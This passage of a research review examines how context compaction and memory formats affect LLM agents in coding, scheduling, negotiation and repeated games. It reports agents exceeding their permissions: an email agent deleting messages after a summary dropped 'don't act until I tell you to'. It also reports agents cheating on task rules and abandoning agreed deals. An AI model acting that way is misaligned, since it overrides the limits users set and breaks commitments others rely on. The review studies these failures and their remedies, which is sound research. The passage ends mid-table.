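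The researchers also point out that cheating could cause the omission rather than result from it, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason to restate the rule. In a game, an agent that decides to attack an ally and then writes a summary may likewise leave out its promise because it no longer intends to keep it. Missing promises would then be correlated with broken ones, even though restoring the promise to the summary might not change what the agent does.

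### What an agent can recover

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* attributes the steady scores to information that survives outside the summary. The goal stays the same throughout the task, and the agent can reread its saved progress from disk, but the rules exist only in the conversation.

The researchers then looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. They found 269 constraints that still applied when compaction occurred, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries dropped 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change. A second judge model found a higher overall loss, 24.5% instead of 19%, but the same contrast between descriptions of what to build and the other two types.

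The argument about files explains why such losses need not lower the score. It does not fully explain why summarizers drop these instructions, since a summarizer short of space could instead leave out whatever the agent can reread. A better explanation is the paper's other suggestion, that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. The model can continue without the rules, though it will not do the task correctly.

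Promises in a game resemble these rules because a player often makes them only once, the board does not show them, and the game can go on without them. A promise to keep out of Burgundy is especially similar because it limits what the agent may do, like "don't touch the login page". A promise to support an attack on Belgium is closer to a description of the next task, which summarizers usually keep. If the coding results carry over to games, summaries should lose promises of restraint more often than promises of action, but none of these studies tested that.

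In some ways, promises should also be easier to keep in a summary than coding rules. Many concern the next turn or two, so they are still near the end of the record when the summarizer reads it. The player who received the promise also has a reason to mention it again. But an agent in a long game may make dozens of promises to several players, each with its own conditions and dates, while the ProgramBench agents had only three fixed rules to remember.

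The harness prints unit positions and chip counts in every prompt, so an agent can reread them much as it would a file, but evidence about opponents usually exists only in earlier messages and moves. *CompAct-Bench* shows how much this difference can matter. It took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway through, and had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5.

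When compaction came three-quarters of the way through a task rather than a quarter, success on web searches, where the evidence is mostly in the conversation, fell from 52.9% to 34.6%, while success on coding rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. To find out how much the saved files contributed, the researchers also ran the coding tasks with no history and no summary. At the three-quarter point, the agent solved 71.9% of the tasks if it started from the partly finished files, but only 15.6% from the original ones. The files therefore preserved much of what the agent needed, and the summary added another 14 points.

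The test is strict because the agent could take no more actions than the successful run had left. Even a little repeated work could make it fail. But the harness always kept the original instructions word for word, so the failures come from losing or misstating what the agent had learned along the way, not from losing the task's rules. In a game, what an agent learns along the way would include most of what it knows about the other players.

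### Why one study found only 17% retention

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report a much lower figure. They added a constraint to a long history, had a summarizer compact it, and checked whether the constraint was still there. On average, only 17% survived. (An earlier version of their test suite was called COMPINT, and the current one is CONPACT.)

Several features of the test make this figure worse than the 81% from real coding sessions. The constraint usually appeared in the first user message, followed by about 100,000 tokens of often unrelated material. Each chat history combined an average of 128 separate conversations to make it long enough, so a summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as no longer relevant. Most of the summarizers were also fairly small open-weight models. GPT-5.4-mini, the one proprietary model, kept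 from 6.7% to 98% of the constraints, depending on the setting.

The two studies also cover different kinds of constraints. Wang and colleagues tested only instructions about how the agent should behave. In the coding sessions, more than a third of the constraints described what to build, and summaries rarely lose those. The coding constraints most comparable to Wang and colleagues' instructions are working instructions and limits on changes, and summaries kept about 64% of these.

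Wang and colleagues also tested summarizers on 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, using the unedited histories of agents that worked on those requests. No summarizer kept more than 28.6% of the constraints, so the artificial histories do not fully explain the losses.

For games, the effect of length may matter more than the average. When the history was 10,000 tokens long, the best summarizers preserved about 90% of the constraints in one set of tasks, and many game logs are nearer to that length. But a game harness may summarize after every round, so small losses add up. If each summary preserved 90% of the promises in the one before, and every promise were equally likely to be dropped each time, 59% would survive five summaries and 35% would survive ten. Real losses may slow down, since a promise already in a short summary may be easier to preserve in the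 next one.

Wang and colleagues also show that a lost instruction can change what an agent does. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a message told it to continue but did not give it permission to delete. The agent then deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The sessions were not fully independent, because they combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the message.

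The email result is much clearer than the ProgramBench result, probably because the agent's next step was exactly what the instruction forbade. In ProgramBench, an agent that forgets the ban on internet access may never need the internet. Germany's forgotten promise about Belgium is more like the email case, because Germany must give orders to the Ruhr army in the next phase.

The researchers then repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the same kind of test as adding one missing sentence to Germany's summary. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction accounts for more than half of the original 30. In the other 13, the agent deleted emails even though it had the instruction. That could be use loss, but the summary may also have misled the agent. In one session, the summary described a request for suggestions as a task to delete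 promotional emails and spam.

Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any constraints into a separate list, and attach the list to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints, and in a test with two possible answers, the agent's choices followed the constraint 93–96% of the time, up from about 54%. Telling the summarizer to preserve every constraint helped less, and on the chat histories it still kept fewer than 40%. Some negotiation experiments apply the same idea to games by giving agents a list of promises.

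### How rewriting turns omissions into errors

Omissions seem to be much more common in summaries than false statements. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) let an agent continue with its full history while a separate model call summarized it, then checked whether the summary contained the information the agent went on to use. In their coding and web-search tasks, omission accounted for about 90% of the failures caused by summarization. In one search, three people were still possible answers, and the summary left out the correct one.

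The remaining failures involved distortion. One agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. Its summary omitted the exception, leaving an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the program broke. A Diplomacy agent could make the same mistake if its summary dropped "this spring" from "France will stay out of Burgundy this spring".

Errors like this can accumulate when an agent keeps revising its notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of colored grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without notes. The model then wrote general lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after each puzzle. After ten rounds with the same puzzles, it solved about 53% of them. When it wrote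 its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every one.

Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved can exaggerate a later decline, because some of the first successes may have been lucky. Two comparisons suggest that luck does not explain the decline here. The lessons written all at once did no harm on the same 19 puzzles. On a larger set of 33, average accuracy kept falling after the notes were in use, from 55.1% after one round of updates to 38.5% after ten.

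To find out which part of the process did the damage, the researchers limited what the model could see or change when it updated its notes:

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Added new notes, with old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but did not edit them | 64.0% |
| Added new notes, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

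Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that reading old notes did at least as much harm as rewriting them, which they call the most damaging step. Banning rewriting while leaving the old notes visible added 7 points, and hiding the notes as well added another 20. A mistaken lesson apparently influences the next one even if the model never edits the old lesson. Some information is also lost when the model first turns a solution into a lesson, since even the best set of notes did worse than the original solutions.

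Prompt length alone does not explain the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Four other models that managed their own notes also improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without notes, reached 80% with them, and had fallen to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped at the end, but less than before.

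These notes contain advice about solving puzzles, not a record of what other people did. In a game, they most resemble a file of strategic lessons or a description of an opponent's style, where the model can wrongly assume that a habit seen in one situation holds in every situation. A dated list of promises gives the model less to generalize about. With either kind of notes, keeping the original record lets the agent go back and check.

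### Can training produce better summaries?

Better summaries can improve an agent's results even if the agent itself doesn't change. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the coding agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of the tasks with the worst summarizer and 55.5% with the best.

The researchers then trained two models with a reward for completing the task, which they applied to both summaries and actions. Scores on two coding benchmarks rose by 4.9 to 6.7 points over the same models using compaction without this training. Part of that improvement came from learning to act better after compaction. Training the summaries added 1.5 to 1.9 points on one benchmark and 4.5 to 7.8 on the other. The trained summaries also preserved the task's requirements somewhat better. A judge model rated them 4.00 out of 5 on average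 for this, compared with 3.67 for a model trained without compaction.

*RECAP* uses a more direct training signal, rewarding a model when it acts on a summary much as it would have acted on the full history. With a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this added 4.6 points on a search benchmark and 4.3 on a coding benchmark, compared with training on task success alone. Rewarding only the summary lowered the search score by 1.5 points and raised the coding score by 1.1. Most of the benefit appeared when the model also learned to act on its summaries as it would have acted on the full history.

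Neither method has been tested in games, and neither would necessarily teach an agent to remember its promises. A reward for winning encourages a model to record a promise only if forgetting it tends to lose the game. RECAP's approach can give full marks to a summary that omits a promise if the agent would have broken that promise even with the full record in view.

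## Negotiation experiments that vary what the agent remembers

Audits show which facts summaries drop, but not whether an agent would have negotiated better with those facts. To test this, researchers have run the same kinds of negotiation while varying what the agents remember. Losing old messages severely hurt performance when agents had to remember what others had refused. But agents that had to keep their own promises made many of their mistakes while those promises were still in their context.

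### Forgotten refusals

The most detailed comparison uses meeting scheduling. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, had a language model organize between 2 and 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees whose calendars it could not see. After two rounds of proposed times and replies, the researchers randomly picked one meeting that was still open and had a workable time, and the organizer had to propose new times for it. To do this well, it needed to know which times the invitees had already turned down.

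The researchers changed only what the organizer could read at that point. They counted how often it proposed a rejected time, over 100 decisions in each setting. With 20 meetings under way, the results were:

| What the organizer could read | Proposals that repeated a rejected time |
|---|---|
| Every reply about every meeting | About 11% |
| Only the conversation about the meeting in question ("best case") | Slightly fewer |
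| Conversations that the model itself chose to keep | 58% |
| Whole conversations, after dropping those inactive longest | 80% |
| The newest messages, after dropping the oldest | 97% |

Another rule, "summarize the old", kept only each sender's latest reply from the older half of the messages. Sreedhar and colleagues plot its result but do not give the number. One weakness of the rule is that if someone rejects Tuesday and later rejects Wednesday, only the second refusal stays in memory. This is also a fixed rule, with no model writing the summary, so none of these memories could contain a false statement, and the experiment measures only the effect of omissions.

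Except for the two controls at the top of the table, every rule was limited to 375, 750 or 1,500 tokens of memory and had to select what to keep before anyone knew which meeting would come up. The best case didn't require selecting in advance because the researchers gave the organizer exactly the conversation it needed.

In a six-message example, the organizer runs two negotiations, A and B, and receives replies from each in turn. The first reply about meeting A (A1) rejects certain hours. After six replies, the memory is full, so the program deletes the two oldest, A1 and B1. The organizer can still read later replies about meeting A, but they don't indicate that an earlier one is missing, so it proposes the hours that A1 rejected. If the program had instead kept all of conversation A and deleted conversation B, the organizer would have seen the refusal.

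When the necessary conversation was intact, the organizer did as well as it did in the best case. The 97% rate is probably so high because a model that has forgotten its first proposals tends to repeat them. The person who sent A1, however, would probably conclude that the organizer was careless or was trying to wear them down.

These results allow a rough estimate of how often each rule kept the right conversation. If the organizer repeats a rejected time in 97% of cases when part of the conversation is missing and in 11% when it is complete, an overall rate of 80% implies that the complete conversation was in memory about 20% of the time, and a rate of 58% implies about 45%. Letting the model choose may have helped because the model could discard settled meetings, which the test did not cover.

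Error rates can also be divided into memory loss and use loss. The organizer still repeated a rejected time in about 11% of cases when it could see every reply, which is use loss. The other 86 percentage points of the 97% error rate are memory loss, caused by missing messages. The short best-case text produced almost the same result as the full record, so the record's length did little harm to the organizer's accuracy.

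The amount of use loss depended on the prompt. In an earlier version of the experiment, the organizer did worse with the full history than in the best case, but the difference disappeared when the researchers corrected the instructions. Without the correction, they might have blamed the long record for errors caused by a faulty prompt.

The memory limits were also very small. Even 1,500 tokens is only about 1,100 words, and the researchers chose limits that favored keeping whole conversations. The control shows that the complete record of 20 meetings fit in the model's context window, but reading it took 10.5 times as many tokens as reading the relevant conversation, so the reason to drop messages at this scale is to save tokens. The 97% figure measures how badly an organizer does once it has lost the refusals it needs, not how often current agents lose them.

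With only two meetings, all the memory rules did about equally well. Their ranking could also change with meeting size. For five meetings with twelve invitees each, keeping whole conversations did worse than dropping the oldest messages.

### Promises the agent can read but does not keep

Sreedhar and colleagues also tested the invitee, which received between 2 and 20 invitations at once and had to answer each one without offering an hour it had already promised to someone else. In every test case, the invitee had promised at least one hour and had another available, so it could always avoid double-booking.

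In 60% to 69% of cases, the invitee offered an hour it had already promised, even though it could see all its earlier replies. This is use loss, because no information was missing. Deleting messages made this worse, so there was memory loss too. Keeping whole conversations had helped the organizer, which needed everything about one meeting, but it worked poorly for the invitee, which needed one fact from each of many conversations.

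The invitee did better with a much shorter memory, a promise list that recorded only the hours it had promised for each open meeting. With 20 invitations, it double-booked in 28% of cases, less than half the rate with the full history. The list left out nearly everything people had said, but it reduced use loss because the invitee no longer had to search 20 conversations for its own promises.

| | Organizer with 20 meetings | Invitee with 20 invitations |
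|---|---|---|
| What it must remember | Other people's refusals about one meeting | Its own promises across all meetings |
| Errors with every message in view | About 11% | 60–69% (range across all loads) |
| Main source of error in the experiment | Missing messages | Misuse of messages it could read |
| Memory that helped most under a tight limit | Conversations the model chose | Promise list |

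The invitee's errors are surprising because the same models were very good at reading a calendar. Their yes-or-no answers from a calendar were correct in 99.9% of 6,880 cases, and they almost never offered an hour marked as busy, so they evidently understood that they should not offer an occupied hour. They seem to have had trouble treating a promise from an earlier message as a calendar entry. If so, a program that wrote each promise into the invitee's calendar might work even better than a separate list, but the researchers did not test this.

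In a simulation, ordinary code can maintain the promise list by recording each hour as soon as the agent promises it, but in free-form bargaining a model first has to recognize the promise and any conditions attached to it. The small model that Wang and colleagues used to list users' instructions caught most of them, but instructions to an assistant are usually more explicit than promises between rivals.

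A Diplomacy player who has made different promises to several rivals is more like the invitee than the organizer. Giving such a player the full transcript may do little to prevent broken promises, and an experimenter who used it as the only control could conclude that memory was not the problem. Adding a short, accurate list of the player's promises would test whether it could keep them if it did not have to find them in the transcript. However, scheduling is more cooperative than Diplomacy, and the invitee gained nothing by double-booking.

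### Carrying the history from one round to the next

In most negotiations, an agent has to remember its own position and everyone else's. In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to agree on a time for a 20-minute meeting within a five-day period. Each agent saw only its own calendar. Every problem had two to five times that suited everyone, and a group succeeded only if it agreed on one of them.

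In the basic version, the agents read their own calendars and the recent conversation. A second version also preserved the history and state of the negotiation from round to round. A third added a prepared list of each agent's free times, and a fourth made the group follow a fixed procedure for proposing times and voting on them. The percentages of 200 problems that the groups solved were:

| Model | Recent conversation | History kept | History and free times | The same with a voting procedure |
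|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 39.5% | 40% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 22.5% | 36.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 17% | 27% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 2% | 42% |

Keeping the history helped every model and almost tripled Qwen-Plus's success rate, but most groups still failed. The voting procedure added at least 23 points for each model, including GPT-5-nano, which had gained almost nothing from keeping the history. These models are small or fairly old, so stronger ones might organize a vote without help.

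One set of calendars shows both problems. When the agents saw only the recent conversation, two of them kept proposing 3 p.m. on the third day, which another agent could not accept. With the history kept and free times listed, the group's records included 8 a.m. on the fourth day, which suited everyone. Four agents voted for it, but the fifth repeated the time without saying yes, and the leader kept treating the proposal as undecided until the rounds ran out. With the voting procedure, the group agreed on that time in round 3.

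Chu and colleagues also examined 40 failed scheduling runs and assigned each one main cause. In 17, the agents never found a suitable time, and in 15 they misjudged one that somebody had proposed. Only four were attributed to memory. The sample combined runs with and without the better memory, so it does not show how often forgetting causes failure when agents see only recent messages. Some causes may also overlap, because agents that forget a time was rejected may keep returning to it instead of exploring others.

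Another experiment took history away from only one side. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) ran 720 games in which two agents bought resources from a shared supply. In one version, each round began with 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent had a budget and three private projects, such as one that turned 1 stone and 5 wood into 9 points. Each could send up to five messages before submitting its purchases. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, both scored zero for the round.

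Each game lasted four rounds. In half the games, the program reset one agent's context after every round, so it could not remember earlier deals. The researchers measured how often the two agents reached the highest possible joint score. When a model played against a copy of itself, resets lowered this rate by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was about 4 points higher with resets.

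These differences are weak evidence about memory. Each model's averages come from 240 rounds with resets and 240 without, so chance could easily produce a difference of 4 or 5 points. Agents in the reset games were also told in their prompts that they would face a different opponent each round, which could change their strategy even if they remembered everything. Yao and colleagues suggest that Claude coped better because it used more of its available messages, which let it rebuild an understanding with its partner after each reset.

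Resets sometimes helped by removing a poor precedent. When the agents' goals were fully compatible, Qwen pairs reached the best joint score in 38% of rounds with their history and 50% with resets. After an acceptable but suboptimal round, pairs with a shared history repeated the same purchases in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 for pairs with resets. The old agreement was accurate information that a good negotiator could have improved on, but the Qwen agents tended to copy it.

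### "Proposer amnesia"

Some agents in these games abandoned a deal almost as soon as they made it. In one round, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. Each would then have enough to complete one project worth 9 points. The partner accepted, repeated its share of the deal and submitted its purchase.

The program then asked the proposer for its own purchase. In its private reasoning, the proposer started again from its list of projects. It worked out that 10 wood, instead of 8, would let it complete its project twice and earn 18 points, so it ordered 2 stone and 10 wood. The two agents had now ordered 12 wood from a supply of 10, so both scored zero.

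Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia", because the agent that suggested the division does not refer to it when deciding what to buy. Despite the name, this is use loss, since the agent could still read its proposal in that round's conversation. The agent's reasoning assumed that the partner had taken "around 5-8 stone as discussed", so it had used one part of the discussion and ignored the agreement about wood.

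It is not clear why a model does this. The request for a purchase contains no reminder of the agreement, and the model treats it as a new problem of how to earn the most points. Yao and colleagues suspect that the model fails to connect the quantities in its earlier proposal with its upcoming purchase. A negotiator has to track how much of each resource belongs to whom through several offers and counteroffers, and then treat the final version as a limit on its own actions. Yao and colleagues based this explanation on transcripts and did not test it directly.

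Deliberate betrayal is a poor explanation for this round, even though the prompt told each agent to maximize its own total reward. Taking all the wood could benefit the proposer only if the partner took none, and the partner had just confirmed that it would take 2. The proposer gave up a near-certain 9 points by trying it.

In a second transcript, an agent offered to take 6 stone and leave 4, and its partner agreed. The first agent then noticed that 10 stone would earn 27 points and announced that it would take all 10, adding that the partner could have "the remaining stone", although none would be left. The partner had already submitted an order for 4 stone, so again both scored zero. Here the agent openly changed its plan, but it still failed to account for a purchase its partner had promised to make.

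To find out how common such reversals were, the researchers had a language model label every round. It marked an abandoned commitment in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds in which joint demand exceeded supply. The label covered more than firm promises. An agent could receive it for saying that it was "leaning toward focusing on stone" and then buying something else without warning. A human also labeled 40 of the rounds, and agreement with the model on this label was moderately good, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

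The 41.7% figure shows that a failed round often followed a conversation in which at least one agent had indicated that it would do something other than what it did. Broken agreements may not have caused all of these failures, because some pairs might have exceeded the supply anyway. The researchers also do not report how many of the abandoned commitments were due to proposer amnesia and how many were deliberate.

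Conversation still helped a lot overall. When the agents' goals conflicted most, they earned 63.2% of the best possible joint reward if they could talk and 18.0% if they could not. Most agreements therefore worked, and a memory that preserved them could be very useful.

To test whether agents abandoned agreements because they misunderstood what their partners needed, Yao and colleagues ran another 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini in which both agents could see each other's projects from the start. The share of rounds in which the agents held conflicting beliefs about the game fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but the rate of abandoned commitments barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%. The agents also became more likely to repeat an inferior division of resources, so they reached the best joint score slightly less often.

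Giving agents more facts about the game thus did not make them keep their agreements. A more direct remedy would be to restate the agreement when the program asks for a purchase: "You agreed to take 2 stone and 8 wood." Yao and colleagues recommend aids of this kind but did not test one. The closest available evidence is the invitee's promise list, which suggests that a reminder could prevent many of these errors but not all, since the invitee still double-booked in 28% of cases when given the list.

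### Remembering who blocks agreements

When the same parties meet repeatedly, it also helps to remember how each of them behaved. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, where five agents negotiated 20 different projects in a row. Each project had five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The other four could always find a deal that suited them all and pass it without the saboteur's vote.

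Each agent carried forward only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, and did not see transcripts of earlier negotiations. After each negotiation, an agent read the public record, which could run to 15 rounds, and reduced it to four numbers, which discards more information than most forms of compaction.

The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores. In one, the model counted signs of good and bad faith, such as keeping a commitment or contradicting an earlier endorsement, and ordinary code calculated the score:

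$$\text{trust} = \frac{\text{positive evidence} + 1}{\text{positive evidence} + \text{negative evidence} + 2}$$

Each negotiation with any evidence added one unit, split between positive and negative, and older evidence lost 10% of its weight each time. An unknown party started at 0.5, and one entirely positive negotiation raised its score to about 0.67. In the other two methods, the model worked out the scores itself, using five prescribed measures in one and its own criteria in the other.

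Even these very short memories preserved the most important information, which was whom to distrust. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method. The researchers concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast because the other models either reached agreement nearly every time without trust scores or often accepted deals below their own minimum.

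Knowing who the saboteur was did not by itself produce more agreements. Agents that received the scores without advice did not reach significantly more deals than agents with no scores. The researchers then took the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and gave them to other Grok agents, along with instructions on how to use trust when proposing and voting. In a setting with one hard bargainer and three more flexible honest agents, agreement rates rose sharply:

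| How Grok formed the scores | Agreements without advice | Agreements with the same scores and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model counts evidence, code calculates | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Five prescribed measures | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Because the agents had the same scores in both columns, the increase of 16.5 to 30.5 points measures use loss. This is a lower bound, since different advice might have worked better. In the main setting, which had two hard bargainers, the increases were only 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

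The advice worked only when the scores contained real information. In the setting with one hard bargainer, Grok agents given the same advice but with every score fixed at 0.5 reached agreement 49% of the time, compared with 45.5% without scores or advice. Replacing the fixed scores with the remembered ones raised agreement by 12.5 to 17 points. Remembered information about past behavior therefore helped, but only when the agents were told how to use it.

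This complicates the usual test for memory loss, because if restoring a fact changes nothing, the fact may be irrelevant or the agent may be unable to use it. An experimenter who had only given the Grok agents their scores would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that past behavior did not matter.

A deal could pass with one vote against it, and the saboteur could be expected to cast that vote, so every honest agent had to vote yes. In the main setting, about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores included a proposal that suited all the honest agents but failed because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting against it. Among Grok's failures, the share was up to 48%. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it rarely (in 0.8% of cases) recognized in its reasoning that this made its own vote decisive.

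With advice, Grok's hard bargainers became more willing to settle with agents they trusted. Gemini did not negotiate better than Grok, although its scores were at least as accurate on average. It often disregarded the scores when it cast a deciding vote against a deal, and advice did not significantly improve its agreement rate over scores alone.

Sarker and colleagues did not include a control in which agents could read the full transcripts of earlier negotiations, so their results do not show how much information the scores left out. One comparison suggests the loss could matter. When Grok agents used their own criteria and had advice, hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while more flexible agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took its constant refusals as a sign that it was predictable and reliable. An agent cannot tell from an inherited score of 0.56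 whether the other party kept its promises or refused every time.

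## Repeated-game experiments that vary how history is shown

In the scheduling experiment, a short list of promises prevented more double-booking than the full conversation did. Repeated games are a cleaner way to study why less text can help, because the whole history is a list of moves and payoffs that an experimenter can shorten, rearrange or falsify. Researchers have judged play by how close players come to equilibrium, how often they cooperate and how many points they earn, and a change in the record can improve one of these measures while making another worse.

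### A traffic game with eight kinds of record

Goodyear and colleagues had 18 GPT-4o agents choose a route to the same destination in each of 40 rounds. Each agent started every round with 400 points and lost some of them depending on its route. Game A had two routes, and each agent on a route with $n$ agents lost $10n + 210$ points. In equilibrium, nine agents take each route and everyone keeps 100 points.

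Each route consists of one road that costs each driver 210 points however many drivers use it, and another that costs each driver 10 points for every driver on it. Game B adds a bridge that lets drivers take both variable-cost roads and avoid the fixed-cost ones. Even with all 18 drivers on it, a variable-cost road costs only 180 points, so a driver always saves points by crossing the bridge. In equilibrium everyone crosses it, pays 360 points and keeps 40, compared with 100 when there is no bridge. This is an example of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can make every driver worse off.

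The agents received one of eight records of the earlier rounds. The formats combined three choices: full chat or summary, everyone's routes or only the agent's own, and payoff or regret (the points missed by not taking the best route). In Game B, the average number of drivers on the bridge depended heavily on the format:

| What the record gave for each round | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
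| Everyone's routes and the agent's payoff | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| The agent's own route and payoff | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's routes and the agent's regret | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| The agent's own route and regret | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The equilibrium is 18, and people playing the same game in an earlier laboratory experiment averaged 14.8. Summaries brought the agents closer to equilibrium in every row, but only slightly in the last. A regret of zero after every bridge crossing apparently made the right choice obvious even in a long chat.

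In Game A, the less crowded route carried about 40% of the drivers (roughly seven) when they had summaries and about 15% (roughly three) when they had the full chat. The average driver keeps 96 points when the split is seven and eleven, and 60 when it is three and fifteen. With the full chat, most drivers crowded onto one route in a typical round, but each route averaged about nine drivers over the whole game, which looks like perfect equilibrium. Agents with summaries also switched routes less often and moved steadily closer to equilibrium over the 40 rounds, while those with the full chat showed little or no such trend.

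The harness computed these summaries from every round, so they contained all the moves and payoffs in the chat. They left out only the agent's earlier replies and the back-and-forth of the conversation. The improvement therefore shows the benefit of a clear structure. The experiment did not test model-written summaries.

Even the records that covered only the agent's own route left out little that mattered. In Game B, the bridge is the best choice whatever the other drivers do. In Game A, an agent can work out the traffic from its own payoff, since keeping 60 points means 13 drivers took its route. The formats therefore differ almost entirely in use loss.

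It is less clear what the agents did wrong with the full chat. Goodyear and colleagues read some of their reasoning and suspect that they paid too much attention to the latest round. One agent saw heavy traffic on its route, predicted that many drivers would switch to the other route, and then switched too. The researchers compared one agent's reasoning in the last round of one game per format. The agents also used GPT-4o, which is an old model, so newer agents may not make the same mistake.

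Playing closer to equilibrium did not always earn more points. Summaries raised payoffs in Game A but generally lowered them in Game B by leading more drivers to take the bridge. Crossing was each driver's best choice given what the others were doing, but it reduced the group's total payoff. Regret is therefore a better measure of how well a single agent used its information than average payoff, which better measures how the group did.

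### Longer histories and less cooperation

Goodyear and colleagues always kept every round, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open-weight models, ranging in size from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of the same model played each other for 500 rounds, with three runs for each history length. The researchers told the agents to maximize their total long-run payoff and that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

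The models played four games in which everyone does well by cooperating but each player is tempted to defect:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets 2 points from the other.
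- In the trust game, both players get 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, and the payoffs for mixed choices depend on their roles.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less when they could see a longer history. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 1% of its trust-game moves with no history, 51% with two rounds and 10% with 80. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92% with two rounds to 21% with 80. Some declines were much smaller, such as Mistral-7B's from 38% to 35% in the trust game.

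In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90% at every length from two rounds up. Five of these were in the prisoner's dilemma, where the models almost always cooperated. They saw hardly any defections there, so these results do not show that they would have forgiven one.

The declines likely occur because defections prompt more defections. A defection disappears from view after two rounds with a two-round history, but stays for 80 with an 80-round history, and every retaliation adds another. Gemma's reasoning in the trust game fits this explanation. It tried cooperating to break a run of defections when it saw two rounds, but when it saw 80, it defected because its opponent had consistently done so. Defecting is sensible against a player who will never cooperate, but this opponent was another copy of Gemma in the same position.

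Liu and colleagues lengthened both players' histories at once, and neither player was optimal. This result is therefore consistent with the proof that a better memory cannot hurt an optimal player whose opponents are fixed.

They also paired an agent that saw two rounds of history with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the Llama-4-Scout agent with the short history cooperated in 32% of rounds and its partner in only 4%. So in at least 28% of rounds, the short-history agent cooperated while its partner defected, which earned it less than defecting would have. When both agents had the short history, they cooperated in 45% of their moves. A short history can therefore help when both agents have it, but it makes an agent easier to exploit when its partner sees more.

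Cooperation usually earned more points in these games. As Gemma's cooperation in the trust game fell from 51% to 10%, its average payoff fell from 8.6 points a round to 5.2. But if the player in one role defects and the other cooperates, they get 20 and 0, which is the same average as mutual cooperation, so the average can hide an unequal split. A higher cooperation rate therefore doesn't always mean a higher average payoff. Mistral-7B with 80 rounds of history cooperated in 35% of its moves and averaged 8.0 points, while Llama-3.3-70B with five rounds cooperated in 47% and averaged 7.6.

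Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, simulated 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with anyone nearby. Adding much shorter histories reduced cooperation from 90% when agents remembered no past interactions to 26% when they remembered one per neighbor and 8% when they remembered three. Unlike Liu and colleagues' agents with no history, these agents could always see whether each neighbor was currently cooperating, which may explain why they cooperated so much without memory. Their prompts also included personality scores, and when these were removed, the agents broadly continued to cooperate even with a longer memory.

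### Replacing the record without shortening it

A longer history differs from a short one in two ways: it has more text, and it usually has more defections. To separate these, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced most of them with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Only the latest rounds were real. They tested this in the trust game with five of the models, and the cooperation rates were:

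| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
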